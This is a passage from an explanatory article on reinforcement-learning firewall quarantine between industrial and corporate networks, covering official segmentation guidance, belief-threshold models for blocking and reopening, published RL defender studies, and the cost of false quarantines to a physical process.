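# Learned Firewall Quarantine Between Industrial and Corporate Networks, and How Reward Design Causes Over-Isolation

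## Industrial networks, corporate networks and the firewall between them

A factory, waterworks or power station usually runs two computer networks. The operational technology (OT) network monitors and controls the physical equipment, while the corporate network, also called IT, carries the company's email, accounts and business software. A firewall between them passes or drops traffic according to rules, and each flow the rules permit is a pathway. When an intruder gets into the corporate network, closing some pathways can keep the intruder away from the equipment. Closing pathways unnecessarily cuts the plant off from data and services it uses, which can disrupt the physical process.

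In learned firewall quarantine, a policy decides when to close and reopen network pathways. The policy is a decision rule that software learns by trial and error through reinforcement learning, which trains it to earn as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that a designer defines. Some reward designs cause over-isolation, in which the policy blocks a pathway, or keeps it blocked, when an open pathway would be expected to do less actual harm. No known study trains a policy specifically on the firewall between industrial and corporate networks and measures over-isolation. The nearest evidence comes from simulated and emulated industrial networks, general cyber-defence simulators and tests of language-model defenders.

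### From a water tank to the office

In a water tank that must stay about half full, for example, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with a target (the set point) and adjusts a valve or pump to correct the difference. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the US standards agency's reference work on the subject, calls this a control loop. Such loops run continuously, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

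The controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that stores the instructions for the process. An operator watches the level on a screen, called a human-machine interface, and can change the set point from there. Engineers load the PLC's program from an engineering workstation, and a database called a historian stores the readings. All of this can run from one second to the next without the office, but office staff use the readings to bill customers and plan production, so companies connect the two networks.

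An attacker can use the same connection. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) built a working replica of a network that controls two water tanks. Their attacker starts with a foothold on the office side, discovers the operator screens and the engineering workstation, scans them for weaknesses, breaks into one and inspects it to learn how it commands the PLCs. The attacker can tamper with a tank only after these steps, most of which happen on ordinary computers.

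Engineers commonly sort this equipment using the Purdue model, a 1989 reference scheme that divides it into levels. Sensors, valves and pumps are at Level 0, PLCs at Level 1 and operator screens at Level 2. Level 3 holds the systems that manage the whole plant, and Levels 4 and 5 hold the company's business systems. Stouffer and colleagues recommend firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 can never connect directly to a PLC. They also note that practice varies a good deal for traffic leaving the plant, and suggest making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones.

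The usual design adds a buffer zone, or demilitarised zone (DMZ), between Levels 3 and 4. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) defines a DMZ as a subnet that separates a local network from untrusted ones. Traffic from either side stops there. The plant leaves a copy of its records in the DMZ and the office reads that copy, so neither network connects directly to the other.

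In practice, OT devices often share a network segment with other company equipment, according to research by the security company Forescout reported in *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026). After attacks on hundreds of US water systems in at least 12 states, an industry coalition complained that much of the affected technology had no segmentation from the rest of the network, and that some had no passwords (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*). This limits where a learned quarantine could work. If a PLC and an office printer share a segment, traffic between them may never pass through the firewall, so the policy has no pathway to close.

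### What crosses the boundary

For the tank, the ordinary traffic looks roughly like this:

| Traffic | Direction of the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Production records | Plant to office | Water levels, flow totals and alarms |
| Orders and recipes | Office to plant | How much to produce, and with which settings |
| Remote maintenance | Both ways | A supplier's engineer inspects or reprograms a PLC |
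| Logins | Requests out, answers in | The company directory confirms an operator's account |
| Time signals | Office or internet to plant | Clock corrections for controllers and logs |

Firewalls take account of both the direction in which data flows and the direction in which a connection starts, which can differ. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which led the work with seven partner countries and agencies, recommends that every connection start inside the plant and reach outwards, so that the plant accepts no incoming connections that an attacker could exploit. For production records, it recommends a one-way transfer from the plant's historian to a second historian in the buffer zone, which office systems then query. For remote maintenance, it recommends a broker, an intermediary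 machine in the buffer zone that relays and records the supplier's session, with access available only while someone needs it.

Logins and time signals are harder to handle because the plant may depend on them without anyone having planned it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance on isolating vital systems, lists them among the dependencies that operators must find and remove before they can disconnect safely. The list also includes shared storage, backup services and the servers that translate machine names into addresses. One remedy, shown in an example design by Stouffer and colleagues, is a separate login server inside the plant. Without something similar, a block aimed at an intruder in the office network could also stop an operator from signing in to the screen that shows the tank.

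### What counts as a quarantine

A quarantine is a temporary block that a defender places on one or more pathways in response to a suspected attack. A false quarantine blocks a pathway that no attacker is using. Cisco (2025), which sells industrial firewalls, describes a manual quarantine in which an administrator responds to a breach on the office side by cutting operations off from the buffer zone until the situation is resolved.

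Segmentation permanently sets which pathways are open in normal operation, and a quarantine temporarily blocks some of what segmentation allows. Isolating a single machine cuts it off from everything, including its neighbours in the plant, while a quarantine at the boundary leaves the plant's internal traffic alone. The sensor can still reach the PLC, and the PLC can still reach the operator's screen.

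A one-way gateway, or data diode, is hardware that physically lets data through in only one direction. It needs no detector and no decision about when to act. It can also stay in service during a quarantine. The NCSC describes a site that closes its other connections but keeps sending measurements out through a diode so that people outside can still monitor the site. However, the Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly deployed diode can drop the handshakes (short exchanges of replies) that some protocols depend on.

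A quarantine is supposed to keep the pumps running, but it can cause a process shutdown that stops them. Stouffer and colleagues note that OT equipment commonly moves to a known safe state when something unexpected happens, and that losing network communication can trigger this. They advise organisations to define how much disruption each component can tolerate before it moves to that state.

A policy that edits firewall rules can close or reopen a pathway in moments, but an attacker who gains control of the firewall can reopen it too. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) rates software-configured controls such as access lists and virtual networks as minimally effective for segregation, and accepts them only as an interim measure. It prefers physical disconnection, but somebody has to plug a disconnected cable back in by hand. Firewall rules are therefore the practical choice for a quarantine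 that software is meant to lift by itself, even though they are weaker, and this makes it more important to secure the firewall's own management connection.

### Reinforcement learning, with one pathway as the example

At each step of reinforcement learning, the policy receives an observation and outputs an action, and the environment returns a reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over many steps.

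Suppose the policy controls only the remote-maintenance pathway and acts once a minute. Its observation might contain the number of packets in the last minute and an anomaly score, which is a detector's measure of how unusual the traffic looks. Its action is to block the pathway or leave it open. As an invented example, the reward could be −1 for each minute the pathway is closed and −50 for each minute an attacker uses it while it is open. A needless one-hour block would then score −60, and two minutes of attack through the open pathway would score −100.

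The designer sets the two penalties, and training searches for the rule that incurs the smallest total penalty, so nobody writes a rule such as "block when the anomaly score passes 0.8". This makes the method attractive, but it is also a weakness, because those two numbers are the policy's only information about the plant's interests. Without the −1 in the example, the best policy would be to block forever.

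Rewards arrive at different times, so the designer must also choose how much the later ones count. The usual choice is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives the total

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the first step's reward, r₂ the second's, and so on. The effect can be large. Again as an illustration with one-minute steps, at γ = 0.99 a charge that falls eight hours from now counts for less than 1% of its face value. At γ = 0.999 it counts for about 62%. A designer who picks the smaller figure has written off most of what happens on the next shift, possibly without noticing.

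An untrained policy acts more or less at random, which would be too dangerous on live equipment, so it trains in a simulator, a program that computes how the network, the attacker and the industrial process respond to each action. The policy responds to thousands of simulated incidents. After each batch, the training algorithm makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely.

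Le and Stadler first ran attacks on an emulation of their tank network, a replica that runs real software and carries real traffic, and recorded the packets. They used the recordings to estimate what a defender would observe at each stage of an attack, then built those estimates into a much faster simulator. Training in the simulator took about an hour on a laptop-class processor. They then tested the trained policies on the emulation.

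Le and Stadler's defender sees only packet counts between parts of the network, which include both ordinary plant traffic and the attacker's. At each step it can keep watching, reset one of the three supervisory computers, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. Le and Stadler express the reward as a cost to minimise, which is the reward with its sign reversed. The cost is the sum of penalties for the attacker's progress on each computer, the condition of each tank and the defensive action, with a penalty of 10 for every step in which a tank is corrupted. Against three types of attack, the better of their two training methods performed nearly as well as a defender that could see the attacker's every move.

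Le and Stadler provide good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a competent defender for a small emulated plant, but weaker evidence about quarantine, because their defender resets machines and never closes a pathway. They also assume that every action takes effect immediately, and they did not test whether their model works on other networks. They leave operational safety limits on the defender's actions to future work.

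### What the official guidance recommends

Stouffer and colleagues are wary of automatic blocking. An intrusion prevention system drops traffic that matches signs of an attack, and they tell organisations to consider how its automated responses could affect the plant before installing one. If the risk is a concern, they suggest placing the device higher in the network, for instance where the buffer zone meets adjacent networks, so that its mistakes are less likely to disturb the equipment. The NCSC also sees a use for such systems at critical network boundaries. The agencies therefore accept some automatic blocking and are most comfortable with it at the boundary between plant and office.

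The guidance assumes that people are in charge of cutting the plant off altogether. Stouffer and colleagues warn that a response may involve disconnections that affect operations, and that responders should understand and communicate those effects. They suggest a response plan that includes an incident commander, operations leadership, safety staff and on-call specialists from both OT and IT. The NCSC asks for a named senior risk owner for each new connection, and a record of whether the connection would make isolation harder later. Le and Stadler also read the guidelines as leaving the response largely to human operators.

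Since late 2025 the agencies have moved from recommending segmentation to asking operators to prepare and rehearse disconnection. The most demanding target is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), which says operators of critical infrastructure should be able to isolate their vital OT for three months while the essential service continues. The NCSC's principles, published in January 2026, describe three ways to isolate a site. A plant with a flat network or few internal controls has little choice but to remove every external connection. A better-segmented plant can close only the affected services, such as one compromised supplier's access, and restore them once the risk has passed. A plant with data diodes can keep the flows through them running and isolate the rest. The second option, available only to plants that are already segmented, is the closest official counterpart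 to quarantining individual pathways. The NCSC adds that some flows may need an exemption if losing them would create unsafe conditions or cause harm on a national scale.

The July 2026 guidance, which CISA (2026) published jointly with the Australian agency, turns isolation into a sequence. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, which announced it, gave advanced AI as one of the things making attackers more capable. In its worked example, a fictitious electricity company closes pathways in five steps as the threat grows:

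1. It stops remote workers from reaching the plant.
2. It stops staff on the premises from reaching the plant remotely.
3. It cuts all connections between OT and other systems.
4. It cuts lower-priority links to other operators' OT.
5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

The company should define the trigger for each step in advance and tie it to its incident response plan. Operators should test the plan regularly and on all vital systems at once, because testing only some of them may miss a dependency. The guidance often uses "must", but the agencies describe those statements as best practice, and legal duties vary by country.

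Like a learned policy, a trigger fixed in advance turns what the defender has observed into an action, but people can read, debate and approve the trigger before anything happens. The guidance gives much less detail on reopening the connection. It warns that isolated systems miss security patches, that outsiders can no longer observe them, and that staff who carry data across on portable drives may bring in an infection, so staying isolated has its own security risks. Yet the five steps in the example all lead towards isolation, and it includes no matching steps or triggers for reopening.

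## Blocking and reopening a pathway as a decision under uncertainty

Deciding when to block or reopen a pathway is hard because nobody can see directly whether an attacker is there. Alerts, packet counts and anomaly scores are only clues, since ordinary traffic can produce them too.

Researchers usually model such problems as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a decision-maker acts in steps without seeing the true state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The one-pathway example below uses invented numbers, and the published models follow it.

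### The parts of the model

Suppose again that the policy controls only the remote-maintenance pathway, and acts once per period.

| Part of the model | For the remote-maintenance pathway |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | Whether an attacker who could use the pathway is present |
| Visible state | Whether the pathway is open or closed |
| Observation | A high or low anomaly score for traffic on the office side |
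| Actions | Block, reopen or wait |
| Transitions | An absent attacker arrives with probability p per period, and a present one leaves with probability q |
| Cost | L for each period in which the pathway is open to an attacker, c for each period in which it is closed, and K for each switch |

An attacker leaves when they give up or when responders remove them. In this version, blocking changes neither p nor q and only stops the attacker from doing harm through the pathway. The detector monitors the office side of the firewall, so it keeps producing scores after a block.

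### Updating the belief

The defender cannot act on the hidden state, so it acts on its belief b, the probability that an attacker is present given all the observations so far. Each period it revises b in two steps. It first allows for arrivals and departures, which gives a forecast f:

f = b(1 − q) + (1 − b)p

It then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation o:

new b = f × P(o if attacker) ÷ [f × P(o if attacker) + (1 − f) × P(o if no attacker)]

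Let p be 0.02% and q be 2%, and let the detector give a high score in 60% of periods with an attacker and 15% of periods without one. The defender starts with a belief of 1%, and the forecast step leaves that almost unchanged. If the first score is high, the new belief is 0.01 × 0.60 divided by (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.15), or about 3.9%. Two more observations give:

| Observation | Forecast | New belief |
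|---|---|---|
| High score | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Low score | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| High score | 1.8% | 6.9% |

A high score is four times as likely with an attacker as without one, but attackers are rare in this example, so most high scores come from ordinary traffic. After two high scores out of three, the defender should still think it about 93% likely that no attacker is present. The calculation treats each score as independent evidence. If one harmless event, such as a supplier uploading a large file, causes several high scores in a row, the estimated probability of an attack will rise too fast.

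### When a block is worth its cost

With a belief of b, leaving the pathway open for one period has an expected cost of b × L. Closing it costs c whether or not an attacker is present. If switching is free, the defender should therefore block when

bL > c, or equivalently b > c/L.

With c = 2 and L = 100, the threshold c/L is 2%. Weather forecasters use the same ratio to decide when a precaution is worth taking.

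A threshold this low produces many false quarantines. When the belief is just above 2%, about 49 blocks in 50 will be false, but the defender is still right to make them because the one correct block prevents more harm than all 50 cause. A high rate of false quarantines is therefore not enough to show over-isolation. An evaluator also has to compare the harm from the policy's blocks with the expected harm from leaving the pathway open, which requires believable values for c and L. The value of c depends on the process and on how long the plant has already been cut off.

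The rule also assumes that a block stops all of the harm. If it stops only 80%, the threshold rises to c/(0.8L), or 2.5%. It is probably a more serious error to count only the harm done within the period, which makes L too low and the threshold too high. An attacker who gets through for one period may plant something that causes damage for weeks, and L has to include that damage.

### Why reopening needs its own threshold

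In the three-observation example, the 2% rule blocks the pathway, reopens it one period later and then blocks it again. In practice, switching usually causes disruption or extra work. A block can cut off a supplier's engineer in the middle of a job, and staff may need to check systems before they reconnect them.

Let each switch cost K, and suppose the defender expects its belief to stay about the same for n periods. Blocking pays if the saving over those periods is larger than the switching cost, so n(bL − c) > K. Reopening pays if n(c − bL) > K. Rearranging gives two thresholds:

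- block when b > c/L + K/(nL)
- reopen when b < c/L − K/(nL)

With K = 10 and n = 10, the defender blocks above 3%, reopens below 1%, and otherwise leaves the pathway as it is. In the example, it would block at 3.9% and keep the pathway closed through the next two observations. Under the single-threshold rule, it would instead incur a penalty of 10 to reopen at 1.8%, save less than 0.2 in that period, and incur another 10 to block again.

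Switching costs discourage reopening more than blocking, because reopening can save at most c, which is 2 per period, while blocking can save up to 98. If K doubles to 20, the blocking threshold rises only from 3% to 4%, but the reopening threshold falls to zero. Over a ten-period horizon, even certainty that the attacker had gone would then not justify reopening. A longer horizon brings the thresholds closer together, so a designer who penalizes switching also has to give the policy a long enough planning horizon.

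The fixed n is a shortcut. An exact solution allows for every later observation and switch. Let Open(b) be the lowest expected future cost when the pathway is currently open, and Closed(b) the lowest when it is closed. The defender can always pay K to move from one to the other, so

−K ≤ Open(b) − Closed(b) ≤ K.

It should block where the difference reaches K, reopen where it reaches −K, and wait in between.

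*Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) derives bounds of the same form for a randomly fluctuating system with two operating modes, and likewise finds a region of inaction between two switching boundaries. It also shows that waiting can be the best choice even when an immediate, permanent switch would bring a net gain. The controller in that paper can see the system's state. Bayraktar and Ludkovski (2007), in *Sequential Tracking of a Hidden Markov Chain Using Point Process Observations*, studied a controller that cannot see the state and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. They noted that switching costs "lead to inertia and hysteresis". Hysteresis means that the right action depends partly on the current setting, as it does with a thermostat. *Sequential tracking of an unobservable two-state Markov process under Brownian noise* (2019)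 shows that, for a hidden state with two values, the best strategy is never to switch if switching costs are too high. These results support the two-threshold structure, although they are general mathematics and none of them concern firewalls.

A wide gap between the thresholds is especially harmful if the block also cuts off the defender's evidence. Suppose the detector monitored only the pathway. A closed pathway carries no traffic, so the belief would change only through the forecast step. In the running example, it would fall from 6.9% towards p/(p + q), about 0.99%, taking 87 periods to drop below 2% and 314 to drop below 1%. With a reopening threshold of 0.9%, the pathway would stay closed forever unless evidence arrived from another source.

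### A published model with one gateway

The closest published counterpart to this one-pathway model is *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021), which concerns an office-type IT network. The defender's only action is to block all outside traffic at the gateway. The hidden state is whether an intrusion is under way. Every 30 seconds, the defender sees the number of warnings, severe alerts and login attempts. Hammar and Stadler proved that an optimal policy blocks once the defender's estimated probability of an intrusion reaches a fixed threshold.

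They estimated the alert patterns from 11,000 periods on an emulated network of 31 components, then trained and evaluated the policies in simulation. The policies worked from running totals of alerts, without access to the belief, but still learned something close to a threshold and were very likely to block once the total passed about 130. They performed close to an upper bound that assumes knowledge of exactly when the intrusion began. A rule that blocked at the first alert acted too early in 80% of episodes. The policy trained against a stealthy attacker, who set off fewer alerts, had a lower alert threshold and blocked before any intrusion more often than the one trained against a noisy attacker.

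The reward was 10 for each period of service, −100 for each period under intrusion, 100 for blocking an intrusion and −100 for blocking too early. These values imply an optimal threshold of at least about 36%, though Hammar and Stadler do not report it. If b is the probability that an intrusion is under way, blocking now has an expected reward of 200b − 100. In their model, an intrusion has a 20% chance of starting in each period, so waiting one period and then blocking has an expected reward of 60b − 50. Waiting is better whenever b is below about 0.36. The one-pathway illustration has a similar structure but a threshold of 2%, so nearly all of the difference comes from the numbers the designer chose.

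A 20% chance of intrusion every 30 seconds would be unrealistically high for a plant. The model also leaves out reopening, since a block ends the episode. A wrongful block receives a single penalty of 100, however long the gateway would have stayed closed, so this model cannot show whether a policy keeps a pathway closed too long.

A follow-up, *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021), adds milder actions. The defender can first revoke user certificates, then block the addresses the detector has flagged, and finally drop all incoming traffic. If higher alert counts point consistently towards an intrusion, the best policy has a series of belief thresholds, each at least as high as the one before. This resembles the staged isolation in the official guidance and has the same weakness on reopening, because the defender can only move forward through these actions.

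### Two water tanks and three hosts

Le and Stadler apply the same approach to their emulated two-tank network. Two of its three supervisory hosts run operator screens, and the third is an engineering workstation. The hidden state includes how far the attacker has got on each host, whether each tank is working normally or corrupted, and the attacker's last action. This gives 7,500 possible states, compared with two in the one-pathway model.

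The observations are counts of packets sent between the subnets, between each supervisory host and the office subnet, and between each PLC and the supervisory subnet. Le and Stadler collected them over 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, or about 14 days. They estimated that a statistical model covering every combination of state and defensive action would need about 100 million observations, so they assumed that the counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at that moment. This assumption is workable for resets but would fail for quarantine, because blocking a pathway directly changes how many packets cross it.

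The defender pays these costs:

| Condition or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attacker has at most discovered a host | 0 |
| Attacker has scanned a host | 0.2 per period |
| Attacker has broken into a host | 1.5 per period |
| Attacker has learned from a host how to command the PLCs | 3.5 per period |
| Tank corrupted | 10 per period |
| Reset one host | 2 |
| Reset one tank's process | 3 |
| Reset everything | 12 |

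Both learning methods use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update, but they give the policy different inputs. The simpler method, k-Obs-PPO, uses the latest k sets of packet counts, and Le and Stadler tried it with k = 1 and k = 4. BF-PPO uses an approximate belief about the state. An exact update over 7,500 states would be too slow, so BF-PPO tracks 500 sampled guesses about the state and uses the share in which a host is compromised as the probability that the host is compromised.

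Le and Stadler trained and tested the policies against three attackers. The opportunistic attacker takes the shortest route to a tank. The explorative one gathers information about the network before tampering with anything, and the adaptive one avoids components the defender has recently reset. Each training run covered 50,000 simulated episodes of 100 periods. Le and Stadler then ran each policy on the emulation for 20 episodes per attacker, which took about 17 hours each time.

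BF-PPO nearly matched the baseline that could fully observe the attack, and it had the lowest costs of the learned policies against all three attackers. The simpler method tended to do better with one set of observations than with four. A belief condenses the whole history into a few probabilities, which in this system were more useful to the policy than a short stretch of raw data.

The second baseline is close to the c/L rule. It multiplies the probability of each condition by its cost per period, and resets a component when the total passes a threshold based on the cost of the reset. If the threshold equals that cost, the defender resets a tank when it is more than 30% likely to be corrupted, because a reset costs 3 and a corrupted tank costs 10 per period. In simulation, BF-PPO consistently beat this rule. Le and Stadler do not explain why, but the cost table suggests a reason. Even a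 host that the attacker has certainly broken into costs only 1.5 per period, which is less than a reset, so a defender following the rule would wait until the attacker had probably gone a step further. Resetting the host earlier would also avoid the cost of every later step, but the rule omits this saving because it compares costs one period at a time. Blocking a pathway early can also avoid later costs in this way.

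BF-PPO did somewhat worse on the emulation than in the simulator. Le and Stadler expected this because they had optimised the policy for a simplified model of the system. The emulation is also a simplified plant, so the gap could be larger on real equipment.

This defender only resets machines and never blocks a pathway, so it incurs a penalty once per reset and has nothing to undo. A reset reboots a machine, changes its credentials and address, and is over by the next period. A quarantine incurs a penalty c in every period until the policy lifts it, and Le and Stadler's model does not include the decision to lift one. They plan to add the missing safety constraints when they test the approach on an industrial partner's testbed.

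### What experts think a disruption costs

*Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Control Network Cyber Security Orchestration* (Mern, Silva and colleagues, 2021) is an earlier study that models a larger plant, though only in simulation, with 83 machines, 50 of them PLCs. The defender chooses among 329 actions once an hour for up to 5,000 hours, or about seven months. It sees the condition of the PLCs but has to infer from unreliable alerts which computers the attacker controls. Mern and colleagues asked network and security experts how disruptive each action would be. For example, rebooting a workstation carried a penalty of 0.01 and reinstalling a server 0.05. The learned policy kept every PLC running, and its action penalties were about 18% lower than those of a policy designed by experts.

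*Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems* (Mern, Hatch and colleagues, 2021), a second paper by the team, changed the reward by multiplying the cost of all defensive actions by 0.1, to give priority to the PLCs, and slightly raising the penalty for a disrupted PLC. An hour with one disrupted PLC carries the same penalty as four workstation reboots under the first reward and 50 under the second, although the experts' figure for a reboot is the same in both papers. Expert cost estimates therefore do not settle the ratio between c and L, because the designer still has to decide how to weigh them against damage to the process.

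The second paper also includes a quarantine action, which moves a workstation to a separate network segment. Using the action again brings the workstation back. This is one of the few published industrial models in which a policy can undo its own isolation. However, the reward penalizes actions only when they complete. Time in quarantine carries no penalty in itself, so the policy has no direct reason to bring a harmless workstation back. The published measures cover PLCs offline, action penalties and the number of compromised machines, but not how long workstations spent in quarantine.

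Mern and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on how a policy chooses actions from its estimates. They built a filter that estimates the condition of each computer by Bayes' rule, and gave its output to both the learned policy and a hand-written policy that chose actions based on those estimates. The learned policy lost no PLCs. The hand-written one ended with an average of 5.6 PLCs offline, and its actions were more than twice as disruptive, so good estimates alone were not enough. The learned policy also needed potential-based shaping during training, which gave it an extra reward for securing compromised machines.

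### Rules as the alternative

Automated responses in industrial networks do not have to be learned. *Self-reconfiguration of industrial control systems as a response to cyberattacks*, a preprint, argues that operators cannot simply copy office responses such as shutting down devices or isolating networks, because the plant's safety depends on its systems staying available. It proposes moving a compromised device's work to healthy devices. The method models the plant as zones linked by conduits, as in the IEC 62443 industrial security standards. A solver then searches for an arrangement that respects each device's capacity and meets each application's needs. Vaudey, Delaval and colleagues (2024) tested the approach in a workshop paper of the same name, using real PLCs running a small training factory.

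*Reconfiguration des systèmes de contrôle industriels en réaction aux cyberattaques* (2025), a summary of a doctoral thesis from the Grenoble computer science laboratory (LIG), describes a system that first isolates the compromised device. It then moves the device's applications and rewrites firewall rules to permit the resulting data flows. The same response therefore closes some routes and opens others to keep the process under control. The system was fast enough in a training factory, but its solver took too long on large artificial plants, so the thesis turns to rules of thumb and precalculated answers for those.

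Le and Stadler class this kind of automated firewall configuration as rule-based because human experts define the responses. It starts when a detector reports a compromised device, and it responds as if the report were true. The report could still be wrong, and whoever sets the detector's alarm level decides how much evidence justifies a response, perhaps without considering the plant's values of c and L.

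The closest comparison of learned and written responses also comes from Mern and colleagues' simulator. Their playbook, a fixed set of responses to alerts, protected all the PLCs against the standard attacker, as the learned policy did, but its actions were about 40% more disruptive. Against a more aggressive attacker, which neither had been designed for, the playbook lost an average of 0.45 PLCs per episode and the learned policy lost none. The playbook was a fairly weak baseline, though. A single alert triggered each response, because Mern and colleagues found it infeasible to write playbooks for every situation, and a rule that waited for several alerts might have caused less disruption.

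Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, objects that rule-based systems depend on experts to configure the rules, which is "both error-prone and inefficient". The criticism is fair, but learned policies also depend on experts, who must estimate how much an hour of disconnection costs and how much damage an attacker could do. Mistakes in those estimates are harder to spot than a badly written rule. The threshold results partly address this problem for a single pathway. If the best policy is to block when the estimated probability of an intrusion is above one threshold and reopen when it is below another, engineers can read both thresholds off the trained policy and check them against the plant's costs before letting it control a firewall.

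## What a false quarantine costs a physical process

In the one-pathway example, the cost of each period the pathway stays closed, c, is fixed. In a real plant, this cost usually starts close to zero and rises, sometimes abruptly, the longer the plant is cut off. It also depends on what the plant is doing when the block begins.

### What stops working, and in what order

Suppose a firewall closes every pathway between a plant and its company's offices when there is no attacker. Within seconds, people outside the plant can no longer see what it is doing. The office's copy of the production records stops updating, and a supplier's engineer who was adjusting a PLC remotely is disconnected. The control loops inside the plant normally keep running.

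Over the next few hours, the plant begins to run short of information it normally gets from the office network. It can finish the orders it already has, but no new ones arrive. It may be unable to switch to another product if the recipe is on an office server. Operators who have already signed in can keep working, but the next shift may be unable to log in if the plant relies on the company directory. Finished goods may also have to wait for quality release, in which a laboratory or quality department approves each batch for sale.

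Plants can often work around these problems for a while. MITRE's *Loss of Productivity and Revenue* (2020), an entry in the US non-profit's catalogue of attacks on industrial systems, describes how ransomware disabled the server a manufacturer used to manage orders and materials. The manufacturer kept its shop floor open using paper and existing orders. After another ransomware infection, the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro switched most of its 160 manufacturing sites to manual operation, which can lower productivity.

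Production stops when the plant runs out of something it needs or has nowhere to put what it makes. Storage may fill with goods that nobody has released or collected, or a raw material may run out because nobody could order more. A plant that pumps its product straight into road tankers might have only minutes before this happens, while one with a large warehouse might have weeks.

### Loss of view, control and production

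A closed boundary can therefore cause three kinds of loss:

- **Loss of view:** people cannot see the state of the process.
- **Loss of control:** people or computers cannot adjust the process.
- **Loss of production:** the plant makes less, or nothing.

MITRE notes that operators can lose their view of a physical process without any effect on the process itself. If they lose control, the process may keep running, though not necessarily in the state they want. MITRE uses "loss" of view or control for lasting effects and "denial" for temporary ones. By that definition, a quarantine usually causes a denial, because view and control return when the pathway reopens.

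When a quarantine closes only the boundary between the corporate and industrial networks, an engineer at head office can no longer see or adjust the process, but an operator in the control room normally still can. Safety systems also normally work without the office connection. They are designed only to make the process fail in a predetermined safe way, so they can prevent an explosion or a spill if something else goes wrong during the block.

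A safe failure can still be expensive. In the Triton attack, which MITRE also lists, intruders put a safety controller into a failed safe state, which automatically shut down the plant and stopped operations for more than a week. No firewall caused that shutdown, but if a block triggers a similar response, reopening the pathway a minute later will not restart the plant.

### A cost curve for a plant that can run alone for eight hours

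The numbers in this example are invented. A plant pumps the liquid it makes into a storage tank that can hold eight hours of output. The tank is empty when the firewall block starts. Road tankers cannot collect the liquid until the office releases it. Each hour of lost production costs 100.

During the first hour, the block costs 1 per hour, mostly in staff time spent on phone calls. It then costs 5 per hour for paperwork and extra staff. After eight hours the tank is full and the plant stops, which costs 100 per hour in lost production plus a one-off 400 to clean, check and restart the equipment. The total cost C of a block lasting t hours is

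- C = t, for t up to 1
- C = 1 + 5(t − 1), for t from 1 to 8
- C = 436 + 100(t − 8), for t above 8

| Length of block | Total cost | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.17 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 16 | 4 |
| 8 hours | 36 | 4.5 |
| 9 hours | 536 | 60 |
| 24 hours | 2,036 | 85 |
| 48 hours | 4,436 | 92 |

The two-day block lasts 288 times as long as the ten-minute one but costs almost 27,000 times as much. Most of the difference comes from crossing the eight-hour limit. The ninth hour alone costs 500, about 14 times as much as the first eight hours together. The curve leaves out the cost of switching, which could account for most of the cost of a short block.

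A flat closed-time charge, which applies the same hourly rate throughout a block, cannot fit this curve. A rate of 92 per hour, the average for a two-day block, is about 90 times too high for a ten-minute block, while a rate of 1 per hour is about 90 times too low for a two-day block.

The curve also changes how sure of an attack the defender should be before it keeps the pathway closed. Suppose an attacker using the open pathway would cause 5,000 of damage per hour. The c/L rule gives a threshold of 0.02% in the first hour and 0.1% until the tank is full. The threshold jumps to 10% for the ninth hour, because keeping the pathway closed would stop the plant. It then falls to 2%, since the plant has already incurred the restart cost and reopening saves only 100 per hour. If the evidence of an attack is weak, the best time to reopen is therefore just before the plant stops. A policy can learn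 this only if its observations include something like the tank level and it looks far enough ahead.

The cost of a block depends as much on the plant's starting state as on the block's length. If the tank is half full when the block begins, the plant stops after four hours, and an eight-hour block costs 816 instead of 36. If the plant has already stopped for planned maintenance, the same block may cost almost nothing, unless the maintenance crew needs a supplier's remote help.

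The cost of a block also depends on earlier blocks. Suppose the policy blocks the pathway for six hours, reopens it for one and then blocks it for another six. During the open hour, tankers remove two hours of output while the plant makes one, so the tank still holds five hours of output when the second block begins. The first block costs 26. The second is equally long but stops the plant after three hours and costs 711, a difference that adding up the hours blocked would miss.

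### Two shutdowns after real attacks

LG Energy Solution, a South Korean battery maker that supplies Tesla and General Motors, detected an attack on its network early on 6 December 2026. It took systems offline across its global operations, and all 15 of its plants stopped, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *South Korean battery maker LG Energy Solution shuts down global production* (2026).

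LG Energy Solution said it had acted to keep the attack from spreading. Antoniuk (2026), in *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production*, reports that security checks confirmed the malware had not been activated. According to media reports, the company's investigation had so far found no evidence that the attackers had gained control of its manufacturing facilities. By these accounts, production stopped because of the response to the attack, not because the malware did damage.

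The restart came in stages. 황 (2026), in *LG엔솔, 이틀 만에 생산시설 15곳 중 13곳 재가동⋯中·인니 2곳 남아*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, gives the sequence:

| Time in South Korea | Hours since the stoppage | Plants running |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December, 3 p.m. | About 32 | 7 of 15 |
| 7 December, 10 p.m. | About 39 | 10 of 15 |
| 8 December, 8 a.m. | About 49 | 13 of 15 |

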